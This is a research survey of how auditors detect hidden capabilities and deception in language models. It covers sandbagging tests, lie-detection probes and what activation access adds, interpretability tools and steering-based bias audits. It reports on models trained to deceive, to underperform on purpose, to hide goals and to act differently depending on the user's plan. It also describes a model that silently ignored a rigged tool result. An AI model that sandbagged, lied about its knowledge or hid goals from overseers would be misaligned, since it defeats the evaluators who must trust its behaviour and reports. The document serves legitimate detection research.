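For a worst-case test, it doesn't matter whether training brings out an existing ability or teaches a new one, since an attacker could use either. The difference does matter for finding out what the model could do before training. Li and Liu (2026) argue in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that the name of the training method doesn't show which of the two happened. They ask instead whether the original model could have produced the behaviour within a realistic number of attempts.

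A formula shows how training can greatly improve a score without adding an ability. Much reinforcement learning rewards good answers while penalising the model for moving away from its original probabilities. If p₀ is an answer's original probability, R its reward and β the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is a new probability

q = p₀ × e^(R/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the original model was right once in a thousand attempts, it will now be right about 96% of the time. If it was right once in a billion, it will still be right only about 0.002% of the time. An evaluator can check for the first case by sampling the original model a few thousand times and looking for correct answers.

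Another approach measures how much a model had to learn from the training examples. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) records the loss on each example just before the model trains on it, subtracts the trained model's average loss on new questions, and adds up the differences. Suppose a model starts by guessing among four options, with a loss of 2 bits, and ends with a loss of 0.2. If the loss drops to 0.2 after the first example, the total is 1.8 bits. If it falls steadily over 1,000 examples, the total is about 900 bits. The final loss is the same in both cases, but the model had far less to learn in the first.

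One example can be enough because it may show the model which kind of answer the evaluator wants. The question "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and a model that can already give all three only needs to learn which one is wanted. A quick early gain may also come only from learning the answer format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend measuring the loss on the answer itself. Their totals also depend on the training procedure, so evaluators need to keep it the same when comparing models.

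In experiments on arithmetic, science questions and other tasks, *Bits That Count* finds that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could close up to half of the gap between an original model and a fully fine-tuned one. At 16 bits each, 100 weights hold 200 bytes, about as much as two sentences of text, which is enough to redirect a model but too little to teach it a science.

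Even so, a jump after one example doesn't prove that a model had a hidden ability. In the game run by Taylor and colleagues, most models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses after training on one successful game. Their opponent always played the same way, so they could win by repeating the moves from that game. A gain can also be larger than the ability that was hidden. Oak's password raised its score on the hacking test by 13 points, while training raised it by about 35, so much of the gain from training was not ability that the lock had hidden. Evaluators can reduce these errors by testing on questions that the demonstration doesn't answer, and by giving a comparable honest model the same training to see how much it improves.

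A score that stays flat after retraining is weaker evidence than one that rises. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model could perform well when it detects training and keep underperforming otherwise. Training can also miss an ability because it uses the wrong task. The blue team trained Oak on programming and reasoning problems, saw no improvement on the hacking test, and lowered its estimate of the probability that Oak was sandbagging from 93% to 49%.

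## Measuring what each level of access adds

A developer that refuses to share activations might agree to answer more queries instead, and an auditor would want to know whether the extra queries make up for the missing activations. Auditing games are a poor guide because the teams often differ in several resources at once. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, separately varied access to the model's internals, the amount of data, and the auditor's computing capacity.

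### Varying three resources together

The researchers start with a task whose right answers they know, such as telling a model's lies from its honest replies. They train a probe, here a small neural network, to do the task using only the information that an auditor with certain resources would have, then test it on cases not used in training. They repeat this for every combination of access, data and compute. For lie detection, they tested 280 combinations on each of four language models, running each combination 64 times.

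At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the model's output. The next level adds log-probabilities or, for a classifier, the score behind its yes-or-no prediction. Each further level adds the activations of one more hidden layer, moving from the output towards the input. Data means the number of queries or labelled examples, and compute means the number of weights in the probe, which excludes the hardware needed to run the audited model.

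Goyal and colleagues draw the results as contour maps with, for example, access on one axis and data on the other. Each contour line, which they call a level curve, joins the combinations that give the same score. An auditor can make up for less access with more data where a curve slopes, but more data doesn't help where the curve runs parallel to the data axis.

Each point on these maps shows the best of 64 runs, chosen by its score on the test cases. A real auditor couldn't choose a probe that way, because it requires knowing the right answers. For a probe given only the text of one model's replies, the best run had an AUROC of 0.81, and the average across runs was 0.78. The AUROC figures for lie detection below are averages over all the runs.

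The auditors in these experiments could read activations, but they couldn't compute gradients, steer the model, retrain it, or choose each query based on earlier answers. The results therefore cover only one of the things a person with the weights can do.

### Estimating a fairness gap

The simplest of the three tasks is to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, such as the shares of men and women that a hiring tool would select. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data with five inputs, and adjusted the training so that some had large gaps and others small ones. The probe estimated the gap from a classifier's answers to between 4 and 100 queries, half from each group.

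Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 weights. The largest possible error is 1. Enlarging the probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

This is to be expected, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs. Suppose a tool selects 60% of one group and 40% of the other. If an auditor simply subtracts the observed rates, the estimate has a standard error of 0.49 with four queries and 0.10 with a hundred. Activations may help predict the classifier's outputs for other queries, but the auditor can estimate the gap from outputs alone. The result supports Cen and Alur's view that black-box access is enough for audits of hiring tools, though Cen is an author of both papers.

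A study of medical models found a similarly small benefit from weights. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict stroke patients' outcomes and made 24 copies with one planted flaw each, such as underestimating a subgroup's risk. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited them with a tool that returned only their predictions, and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. In a separate comparison on two neural networks without planted flaws, its description of a network accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the predictions when it had the weights, and 94.7% when it could only send queries.

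That comparison included only six runs with access to weights. The flaws were also easy to reach by querying, since each planted subgroup covered 6% to 13% of the patients in the training data. Neither study shows that querying would find a fault that affects one input in a million.

### Detecting falsified answers

In the next task, a developer cheats by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. A lender might do this to hide an unfair refusal, by reporting the approval that its model gave to a similar applicant. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers for this task. They chose each substitute input so that the classifier made the opposite prediction with about the same confidence, then tested whether the probe could detect the substitutions in classifiers that had not been used to train it.

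When the probe saw only the prediction, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, no better than guessing, however much data or compute it had. Either input could have produced a "yes", so the answer alone gives no sign of a substitution. On average across the amounts of data and compute, access to the score behind the prediction raised the AUROC by 0.08. Adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the first hidden layer by 0.05, bringing it to about 0.69. The first hidden layer is nearest the input, so it probably keeps details that later layers have lost. More data helped up to about 100 queries per classifier, but only when the probe could see more than the prediction.

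How much the internals add depends on how carefully the developer cheats. Goyal and colleagues also tried a cruder method, which picked the nearest input with the opposite prediction and ignored confidence. Those inputs tended to lie close to the boundary between "yes" and "no", so the score behind the prediction was enough to detect them almost perfectly. A more determined developer might also invent the activations, but the experiment did not test this.

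An auditor who had the weights could run the query and compare the result with the developer's answer, without training a probe. This would expose a substitution as long as the auditor's copy matched the model in use. The probe is useful when an auditor has to rely on the developer to supply the activations.

### Detecting lies about simple facts

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights: Mistral Small 3.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. The conversations came from Liars' Bench, a dataset that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025 for testing lie detectors. In each conversation, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, and the system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and wrongly answered a question it normally gets right.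 In one example, Llama denied that Bishkek is a city and described it as a type of Kyrgyz cuisine.

The probe received the question and the reply but not the system prompt. At the second level of access, it also received eight numbers summarising the reply's log-probabilities. Each hidden layer then added 256 numbers, obtained by averaging the activations over the reply and compressing the result. The table gives the AUROC for the largest probe.

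| Model | 3,000 transcripts, no activations | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
| Average | 0.904 | 0.924 | 0.981 |

On average, 3,000 transcripts with log-probabilities but no activations gave an AUROC of 0.90, while 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave 0.92. Thirty times as much data didn't quite make up for the missing layer. With the layer and all 3,000 transcripts, the probe reached 0.98, meaning it ranked a random honest reply as more suspicious than a random lie about 2% of the time, compared with 10% for the same number of transcripts without activations.

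The benefit of having the layer, compared with having more transcripts, varied a great deal between models. On Gemma the two helped almost exactly as much as each other, and on Mistral the extra transcripts helped more. On Qwen, 100 transcripts with the layer gave much better results than 3,000 without it. An auditor who relied on a comparison from one model could easily choose the less useful option for another.

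Nearly all the benefit of activations came from the first layer opened, the one nearest the output. With 3,000 transcripts, that layer raised the average from 0.90 to 0.98, and adding the five deeper layers raised it only to 0.99. More compute made little difference, since making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Logistic regression, a simpler method with no hidden layers, did about as well as the best probes.

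The design probably overstates what activations add, because the probe received the text only as compressed counts of the tokens in the question and reply, without their order. Anyone who knows that Bishkek is a city can see that Llama's reply is false, and in this dataset the false replies are the lies. A capable language model given only the transcript would probably have detected them very well. The results therefore apply to an auditor who can't check the facts. Some of the jump at the first hidden layer may also come from giving the probe 256 new numbers, compared with only eight from the log-probabilities.

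### Lies of a new kind

Auditors rarely have labelled examples of the lies that worry them most, so a probe needs to work on lies unlike those it was trained on. Goyal and colleagues tested their probes, without retraining them, on three other parts of Liars' Bench. In one, a user describes a harmful plan and asks whether the model knows the answer to a question about weapons or hacking, and the model falsely says it doesn't. In another, a similar user asks for the answer itself, and the model picks a wrong option. In the third, the model makes false statements about its own character.

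With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind of lie the probes had learned from and 0.67 on new kinds. For denials of knowledge, going from text alone to full access raised the score from 0.63 to 0.87 on Qwen and from 0.41 to 0.68 on Mistral, but only from 0.54 to 0.56 on Llama. For wrong choices, going from log-probabilities to every layer lowered the score from 0.57 to 0.49 on Llama and from 0.56 to 0.47 on Mistral. More data also tended to lower scores when the probe had activations. Going from 100 transcripts to 3,000 reduced the average score on new kinds of lie by 0.015 to 0.028, depending on the number of layers.

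Goyal and colleagues suggest that overfitting explains this. A probe learns whatever separates the lies from the honest replies in its training examples. Every lie here followed an instruction to deceive, and the model's activations may carry traces of that instruction even though the probe never sees the system prompt. A probe that had learned to recognise the instruction would score very well on similar examples and fail on a model that lies for another reason. More layers and more transcripts would let it fit such details more closely. Log-probabilities reflect the model's confidence in its words, which may carry over better from one kind of lie to another. Consistent with this explanation, the probes for Llama transferred best to the false self-descriptions, where the system prompt can also contain an instruction to lie.

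*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) also found this kind of mistake in many of the eight probes it examined from earlier work. These probes strongly tracked things that merely correlated with truth in their training data, such as whether the model was following instructions or how likely its reply was.

The activations may contain the information despite this failure. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested several kinds of probe on Mistral Small 3.1. Probes trained on other lies had an average AUROC between 0.41 and 0.48 on four parts of Liars' Bench. When they trained a new probe on half of each part and tested it on the other half, the average was 0.93. On denials of dangerous knowledge, an ordinary linear probe trained on other lies had an AUROC of about 0.13, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Reversing its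 scores would have raised this to about 0.87, but an auditor without labelled examples would have no reason to reverse them.

An auditor who knows what type of deception to expect can do better. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that matching probes to types of deception could raise performance by 0.108, compared with 0.032 for the best single probe. The 0.108 gain relies on choosing the best probe for each type with hindsight, but tests on synthetic data suggested that knowing the type in advance often helps too.

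Faulty labels may account for some of the apparent failure. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) used another language model to check the wrong-choice lies that Liars' Bench attributes to Llama. The checking model disagreed with the answer marked correct in 34% of them. If all those replies were honest and every other label was right, a perfect lie detector would score 0.83 on this set instead of 1. Faulty labels would then explain about a third of the gap between 1 and Llama's 0.49.

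### Comparing lie detectors by access

Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) proposed a fairer way to measure the value of activations in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), they compare the same monitor with and without a probe's scores. Any weakness in how the monitor reads the text then affects both sides of the comparison. Goyal and colleagues summarise the result as a weak advantage for white-box probes.

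According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, white-box access tends to help less than researchers hope when the transcript already answers the question. It can help more when the transcript doesn't, as when a model denies knowing something and only its earlier answers show otherwise. But Kretschmar and colleagues found that existing detectors were especially likely to fail on lies of this kind.

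Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute looked for such lies in models that had learned to keep a secret. They point out that a model trained to say something false isn't lying if it has come to believe it or repeats it by reflex. They therefore trained 13 models that write out their reasoning, and kept only replies where the reasoning showed that the model knew the truth. One model, for example, took the user to be a woman and used feminine forms when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender.

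They compared three detectors on these models and on ordinary models that had instructions to lie:

| Detector | Access | AUROC, instructed to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to 50 unrelated questions | Log-probabilities | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Probe on the reply | Activations | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | Activations | 0.87 | 0.75 |

All three did much worse on the models trained to lie, although the activation probes' performance dropped less. A language model that read the written reasoning did better than any of them, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning. An outsider may not be able to see a closed model's reasoning.

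One of their side experiments changes little besides the level of access. After each possible lie, they asked the model the same 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions, then trained one classifier on the log-probabilities of the answers and another on the activations at the same points. They scored each classifier by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies and the share of honest replies it classified correctly. On models instructed to lie, the median was 0.81 with log-probabilities and 0.76 with activations. An auditor can therefore get a worse result with deeper access, but the test doesn't show that activations are less informative, because the two classifiers were of different types and the second read only one layer.

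More varied training data seems to make probes transfer much better. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts from 28 sources, including games of deception, role-play and false reports about tool use. Some of the probes also read several layers and many tokens together. The team tested the probes on one kind of model it had trained itself and seven that Cooney and colleagues had trained, asking each model about a hidden goal that it had and others that it didn't. The same denial can be a lie from one model and true from another, so a reader can't tell which it is from the words alone.

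The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that hid the user's gender, and 0.63 on one trained to underperform in mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues used only cases where the written reasoning clearly showed whether the denial was a lie, so less clear cases could be harder to classify. Still, the results suggest that the poor transfer Goyal and colleagues found came partly from training on a single kind of lie.

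A much simpler method that doesn't use activations did just as well. Hollinsworth and colleagues followed the denial with the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the log-probabilities of "No" and "Yes". The median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe. Goyal and colleagues gave their probe a summary of the log-probabilities of the original reply, without a follow-up question. A well-chosen question might therefore have recovered some of the benefit that they attribute to the first hidden layer. However, when Hollinsworth and colleagues used hints to pressure models into changing their answers to exam questions, the probe detected the changes better than the log-probabilities did on three of the models.

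Even a good probe can fail when the prompt changes. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company, but to behave normally when the system prompt said that the user was on the free plan. With the threshold set to flag 2% of honest denials, the probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers. It flagged the same denial only 2% of the time when the model gave it to a free user. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the hidden goal when serving free users. An auditor who tested only the free plan would have missed the goal, even with access to the model's activations.

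## Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Most of the models in the experiments so far misbehaved because researchers had trained or instructed them to. Ordinary models also do odd things that nobody intended, such as answering an English question in Russian. Nobody knows the cause of such behaviour in advance, so researchers can't check an explanation against it. They can still test whether the explanation predicts what the model will do when they change the input.

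### Judging an explanation by its predictions

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls this property counterfactual simulatability. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about how the model behaves.

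An explanation can be true and still fail this test. GPT-4's answer to one question was that a bacon sandwich is hard to find in Casablanca, and its explanation was that most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is uncommon there. When the researchers asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, its answer was no.

Chen and colleagues measure the precision and generality of a model's explanations. Precision is the share of the answers implied by an explanation for new questions that match the model's actual answers. If an explanation implies answers to eight of ten new questions and the model gives six of those answers, the explanation's precision is 75%. Generality is one minus the average similarity between the questions the explanation covers, so an explanation that applies to more varied questions scores higher. On yes-or-no questions, explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision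 of about 80%, and the explanations that people found more convincing were no more precise.

The weights do badly by this standard. Chen and colleagues point out that a person can predict almost nothing about what a model does by reading its raw weights, even though they are a perfectly faithful account of it, since a computer can run them and get the right output every time. Someone with the weights therefore still needs a tool to turn them, or the activations they produce, into something a reader can use.

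A reader may also predict a model's behaviour well without any explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore compares the predictions that people and language models make before and after they see the explanation, and counts only the improvement in the explanation's favour.

### A mistake about random numbers

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to test whether reading a model's activations helps explain its ordinary behaviour. In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum, with parameters "max" and "min". The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to one less than "max", then adds "min". If "max" is 10 and "min" is 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 replies, Gemma misstated the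 range, typically as 2 to 9.

The names suggest a range that the arithmetic doesn't produce. When the investigators renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 replies. They also tried other edits:

| Prompt | Replies with the mistake |
|---|---|
| Original, with "max" and "min" | 87% |
| "a" and "b" | 3% |
| "a" and "min" | 17% |
| "max" and "offset" | 7% |
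| "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Original names, with a comment explaining what each does | 73% |
| Original names, without the rest of the script | 93% |

Either name alone causes few mistakes, but a different pair of names that suggests limits causes a good number. The rest of the script is not the cause, because the mistake persists without it. This is the kind of rule that Holtzman and colleagues ask for, with evidence of a cause in the prompt. It doesn't explain how the names affect Gemma's computation, or which training examples gave them this effect.

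The investigators only had to edit the prompt and collect more replies. A customer of a closed model could do the same if the model stayed unchanged and the usage limits allowed a few hundred queries.

### From odd replies to testable claims

Karvonen and colleagues automated the search for such cases. They took 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations between people and chatbots, and collected 30 replies to each from the model under study. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, read the replies and flagged unexpected behaviour that occurred at least 30% of the time. It then investigated each behaviour with about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt, collecting 30 replies for each edit. Another model counted how often the behaviour appeared, and a judge scored how well the experiments supported the proposed cause. An investigation cost about $1.90 in fees, excluding the cost of running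 the model under study.

Each investigation produced up to four claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out claims in between. Renaming "max" and "min" changed the rate by 83 points, so that claim counts as true.

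The wide gap between the thresholds guards against mislabelling edits by chance. With 30 replies, the standard error is about 9 points for a rate near 50% and about 13 points for the difference between two such rates. A single cut-off at 30 points would have mislabelled many borderline edits. The false claims are also hard to dismiss, because the investigator had thought each of those edits worth trying.

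The researchers then removed claims whose cause was vague, whose edit changed several things at once, or whose result did not recur in a second test. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Qwen3 8B, a smaller open-weight model. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also use a tool up to five times to read the model's activations.

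### Three tools that read activations

The study compared three tools, all of which researchers had already used with some success to find planted behaviours.

An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model under study and learns to answer questions about activations that researchers insert into its prompt. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models to answer questions about system prompts, answer yes-or-no questions about texts, and guess the words that came before or after the ones that produced the activations. The predictor chose part of the conversation and asked the oracle about it.

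A natural-language autoencoder consists of two language models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained the two models together, rewarding descriptions that made the rebuilt activation more accurate.

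The remaining tool was a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into labelled features. The predictor chose up to 32 tokens at a time and received the labels of the 15 most active features for each token.

None of the tools helped. The table gives the AUROC for the claims about Gemma, with three different language models as the predictor.

| Information for the predictor | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
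|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

The result was the same for Qwen3 8B and for the claims before filtering. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 try overnight to improve the instructions and settings for each tool, but it found no change that produced a gain.

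### Topics without causes

Each claim links a feature of the prompt to a behaviour. The tools' output usually mentioned both but almost never connected them. Karvonen and colleagues checked the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for 479 claims in which the edit did change the behaviour. For three of these claims (0.6%), the descriptions explicitly stated that the feature caused the behaviour. Checking every token of the conversation, instead of only those the predictor had chosen, raised the figure to 1.2%.

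Weaker hints were common. At least one description supported the proposed link for 47% of the true claims, but also for 30% of the false ones. The hints mostly repeated information the predictor already had from the conversation, and adding them to its estimates raised the AUROC by 0.001.

The descriptions sometimes helped. In one conversation, Gemma recommended a program called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The predictor estimated the probability that Gemma would change its recommendation if reminded that the chatbot must reply in natural language. It lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25 because the descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished programs that can generate text from those that can't. The reminder had no effect, so the lower estimate was more accurate.

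In another conversation, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming service Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user hadn't mentioned. The name was in the prompt as a default setting for an unrelated tool, and changing that setting removed the behaviour. But the autoencoder's descriptions were full of references to famous streamers, and xqc is a famous streamer. The predictor's explanation was that Gemma had picked a celebrity, and it lowered its estimate for the true claim from 0.56 to 0.32.

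Such gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The autoencoder's descriptions mostly shifted the predictor towards predicting that an edit would make no difference. This raised its accuracy on false claims from 74% to 81% and lowered it on true ones from 73% to 63%.

Another weakness of activation oracles, according to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), is that they can do well on a test by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and answering from that text. An oracle that does this is of little use to someone who already has the text.

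### How far the negative result reaches

The predictors could read activations but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues ruled out interventions because editing the prompt would reveal the answer, and changing the activations directly would come close to revealing it. Their experiment therefore tests only one use of the weights and leaves out steering, which can provide evidence of a cause.

The task also has no practical use in itself, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge, because anyone who can query the model can run the edit to see the result. They chose cases with checkable answers to learn how far to trust the tools where answers can't be checked. But activations may be most useful when no edit isolates the cause, and the test includes only cases where one does. The highest possible score is also unknown, since some effects may be unpredictable until somebody tries the edit.

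All three tools also describe activations at particular points in the computation. How a parameter name leads to a wrong answer may depend on how the weights transform one activation into the next. The study did not try circuit analysis, which traces those steps. It also did not try gradients, the only tools that reliably helped in the *Pando* experiments when the models gave no explanation or a false one.

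Even so, the result weakens the case for these tools that was based on experiments with planted behaviours. Narrow training often makes a planted subject show up where the prompt gives no reason for it, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. In the randomNum case, however, the cause was two clearly visible words, and the difficulty was knowing that they mattered.

### Whether models have special knowledge of themselves

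Another way to get an explanation is to ask the model. When Qwen3 8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 replies, and its written reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. The show was first on the list. When Karvonen and colleagues moved it to the end, the model picked it in 4 of 30 replies.

Training might make a model's reports about itself more accurate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the privileged access hypothesis, which holds that a model can, when properly prompted or trained, report facts about its own computation that others can't reliably recover from its behaviour. If the hypothesis is true, a model should be able to explain itself better than another model with the same evidence could explain it.

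Karvonen and colleagues tested this with Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained both models on the same set of about 24,000 claims about Qwen's behaviour, then asked both to judge new claims about Qwen. They also repeated the experiment with claims about Llama. In both cases, the other model did as well as the one predicting itself. Training made the models much better at predicting their own behaviour, about as good as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. But they apparently improved because they had learned general patterns that any model could learn.

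Other studies disagree. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) finds that a model learns to explain its own features, and the effects of changes to its activations or input, better than other models learn to explain them, even when the other models are more capable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers help predict their behaviour more than explanations by models from other families do. The models in that study explained classifications of tabular data, which are much more uniform than odd replies in real conversations.

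Karvonen and colleagues are unsure what explains the difference. The effect may be fragile, or it may need more training data to appear when the behaviours are so varied. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites another negative result, in which models predicted their own sampling temperature no better than they predicted that of other models. That is a harsh test, because the temperature isn't part of the weights.

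Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to write open-ended explanations of their own behaviour. These helped weaker language models predict the effect of an edit but misled stronger ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. Until such explanations are more reliable, someone has to check them by experiment.

### Steering as an audit

In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) intervened on activations to test whether language models' decisions depend on gender or race. The usual black-box test changes a word in the prompt, such as "male" to "female", and compares the results. But a model may also infer gender from a name or a hobby, and testers can't list every clue.

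Their method first finds a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to gender. For each input, it removes whatever the activation already contains along that direction and then adds a chosen amount:

h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv

Here h is the original activation, v is the gender direction, v̂ is v scaled to length 1, and ρ is how far h lies from a neutral point along that direction. The amount λ runs from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine). The sensitivity score is the slope of a line through the model's outputs at different values of λ. If the predicted probability of bad credit is 34% at −1, 32% at 0 and 30% at 1, the slope is −2 percentage points per unit of λ.

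Cyberey and colleagues tried this on simulated decisions about credit, university admissions, medical questions and criminal trials. Both steering and the black-box tests showed little bias in admissions and medicine, which suggests that steering doesn't always produce a large effect. The credit results differed more. The table shows the gender bias in predictions of bad credit, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean the model rated women as better risks than men.

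| Model | Gender stated in prompt | Most strongly gendered names | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.7 | −4.3 | −5.1 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.2 | −2.9 | −2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.3 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | 1.1 | −1.8 | −3.7 |

The test with names is the most informative part of the study because it checks whether any real input has the same kind of effect as steering. For Llama, stating the applicant's gender made almost no difference, but very masculine and very feminine names produced a gap nearly as large as steering did. Fin-Llama3, a version of Llama adapted for finance, appeared to favour men when the prompt stated the gender, but names and steering both showed the opposite. Steering therefore pointed to a bias that the obvious black-box test, stating the gender in the prompt, did not reveal.

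A better black-box test found most of it too, although the researchers ran that test to check the steering result. The gap depended heavily on which names the test used. When it included all names that belong to one sex at least 90% of the time, Llama's gap fell from 4.3 points to 1.3. The steering score may therefore overstate the effect on typical applicants. The score is also a slope whose size depends on how the researchers scaled the gender direction, so it can't be compared directly with a difference between two groups.

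The simulated trials are harder to interpret. Steering towards the direction for Black speakers raised the conviction rate in all four models, by 20 points in Saul-7B, a model adapted for legal work. A second direction, derived from other texts, raised the rate in Saul-7B by 5 points. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, all four models convicted Black defendants less often than white ones, by 6 to 15 points. Cyberey and colleagues treat the conflict between black-box tests as a sign that such tests are unreliable. In their results, steering with either direction always disadvantages the same group, except where the difference is close to zero. But they report no test for race equivalent to the names test, so it is unclear which real defendants, if any, the models would treat in the way steering predicts.

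Steering can show that an output depends on a direction in the activations, which the three reading tools could not. Cyberey and colleagues note that steering doesn't identify which input words trigger the effect. An auditor still has to edit prompts to find them, though the steering result can suggest which edits to try.

### Four diagnoses and whether anyone could have guessed them

Developers can combine weights with training data and internal records, and some have published accounts of tracing a natural behaviour to its cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic describe several cases in which they used a natural-language autoencoder on Claude Opus 4.6.

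Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka, which might have hinted at Russian. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The activations led them to suspect faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They needed access to the training data to confirm this, and later found such examples there.

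In another case, the model had to use a calculator that was rigged to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer while reading the question and relied on that instead of the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then used attribution graphs, a gradient-based method for estimating which features affect an output, and found that the earlier answer influenced the output more than the tool's result did.

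They also studied how the model completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The descriptions mentioned "rabbit" before the model started the second line. The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The new line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The plan in the description was therefore connected to the output, though the steering often produced clumsy lines.

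In the remaining case, the model kept giving a wrong answer to a mathematics problem even though its own calculations produced the right one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already suspected that the model had memorised the problem with a wrong answer, and used the autoencoder to investigate.

Karvonen and colleagues asked whether the tool was needed to arrive at these ideas. They gave two older models, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, a description of each behaviour and asked for their five best guesses at the cause. Both models had finished training before the autoencoder paper appeared. The table shows how often, in ten attempts, the published cause was the first guess or among the first three.

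| Behaviour | Opus 4.1, first guess | Opus 4.1, first three | Opus 4.5, first guess | Opus 4.5, first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching language | 9 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Ignoring the tool's result | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Planning a rhyme | 2 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Repeating a wrong answer | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model will rarely need more than 10 to 100 guesses to reach a roughly correct explanation. If so, they argue, it is important to get better at telling which explanation is right. The check may somewhat overstate how well guessing works, because the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes and may have picked out the relevant details. It also doesn't cover the experiments that came afterwards. Someone who guesses that the model planned its rhyme still has to test the idea, which the researchers in that case did by intervening on activations.

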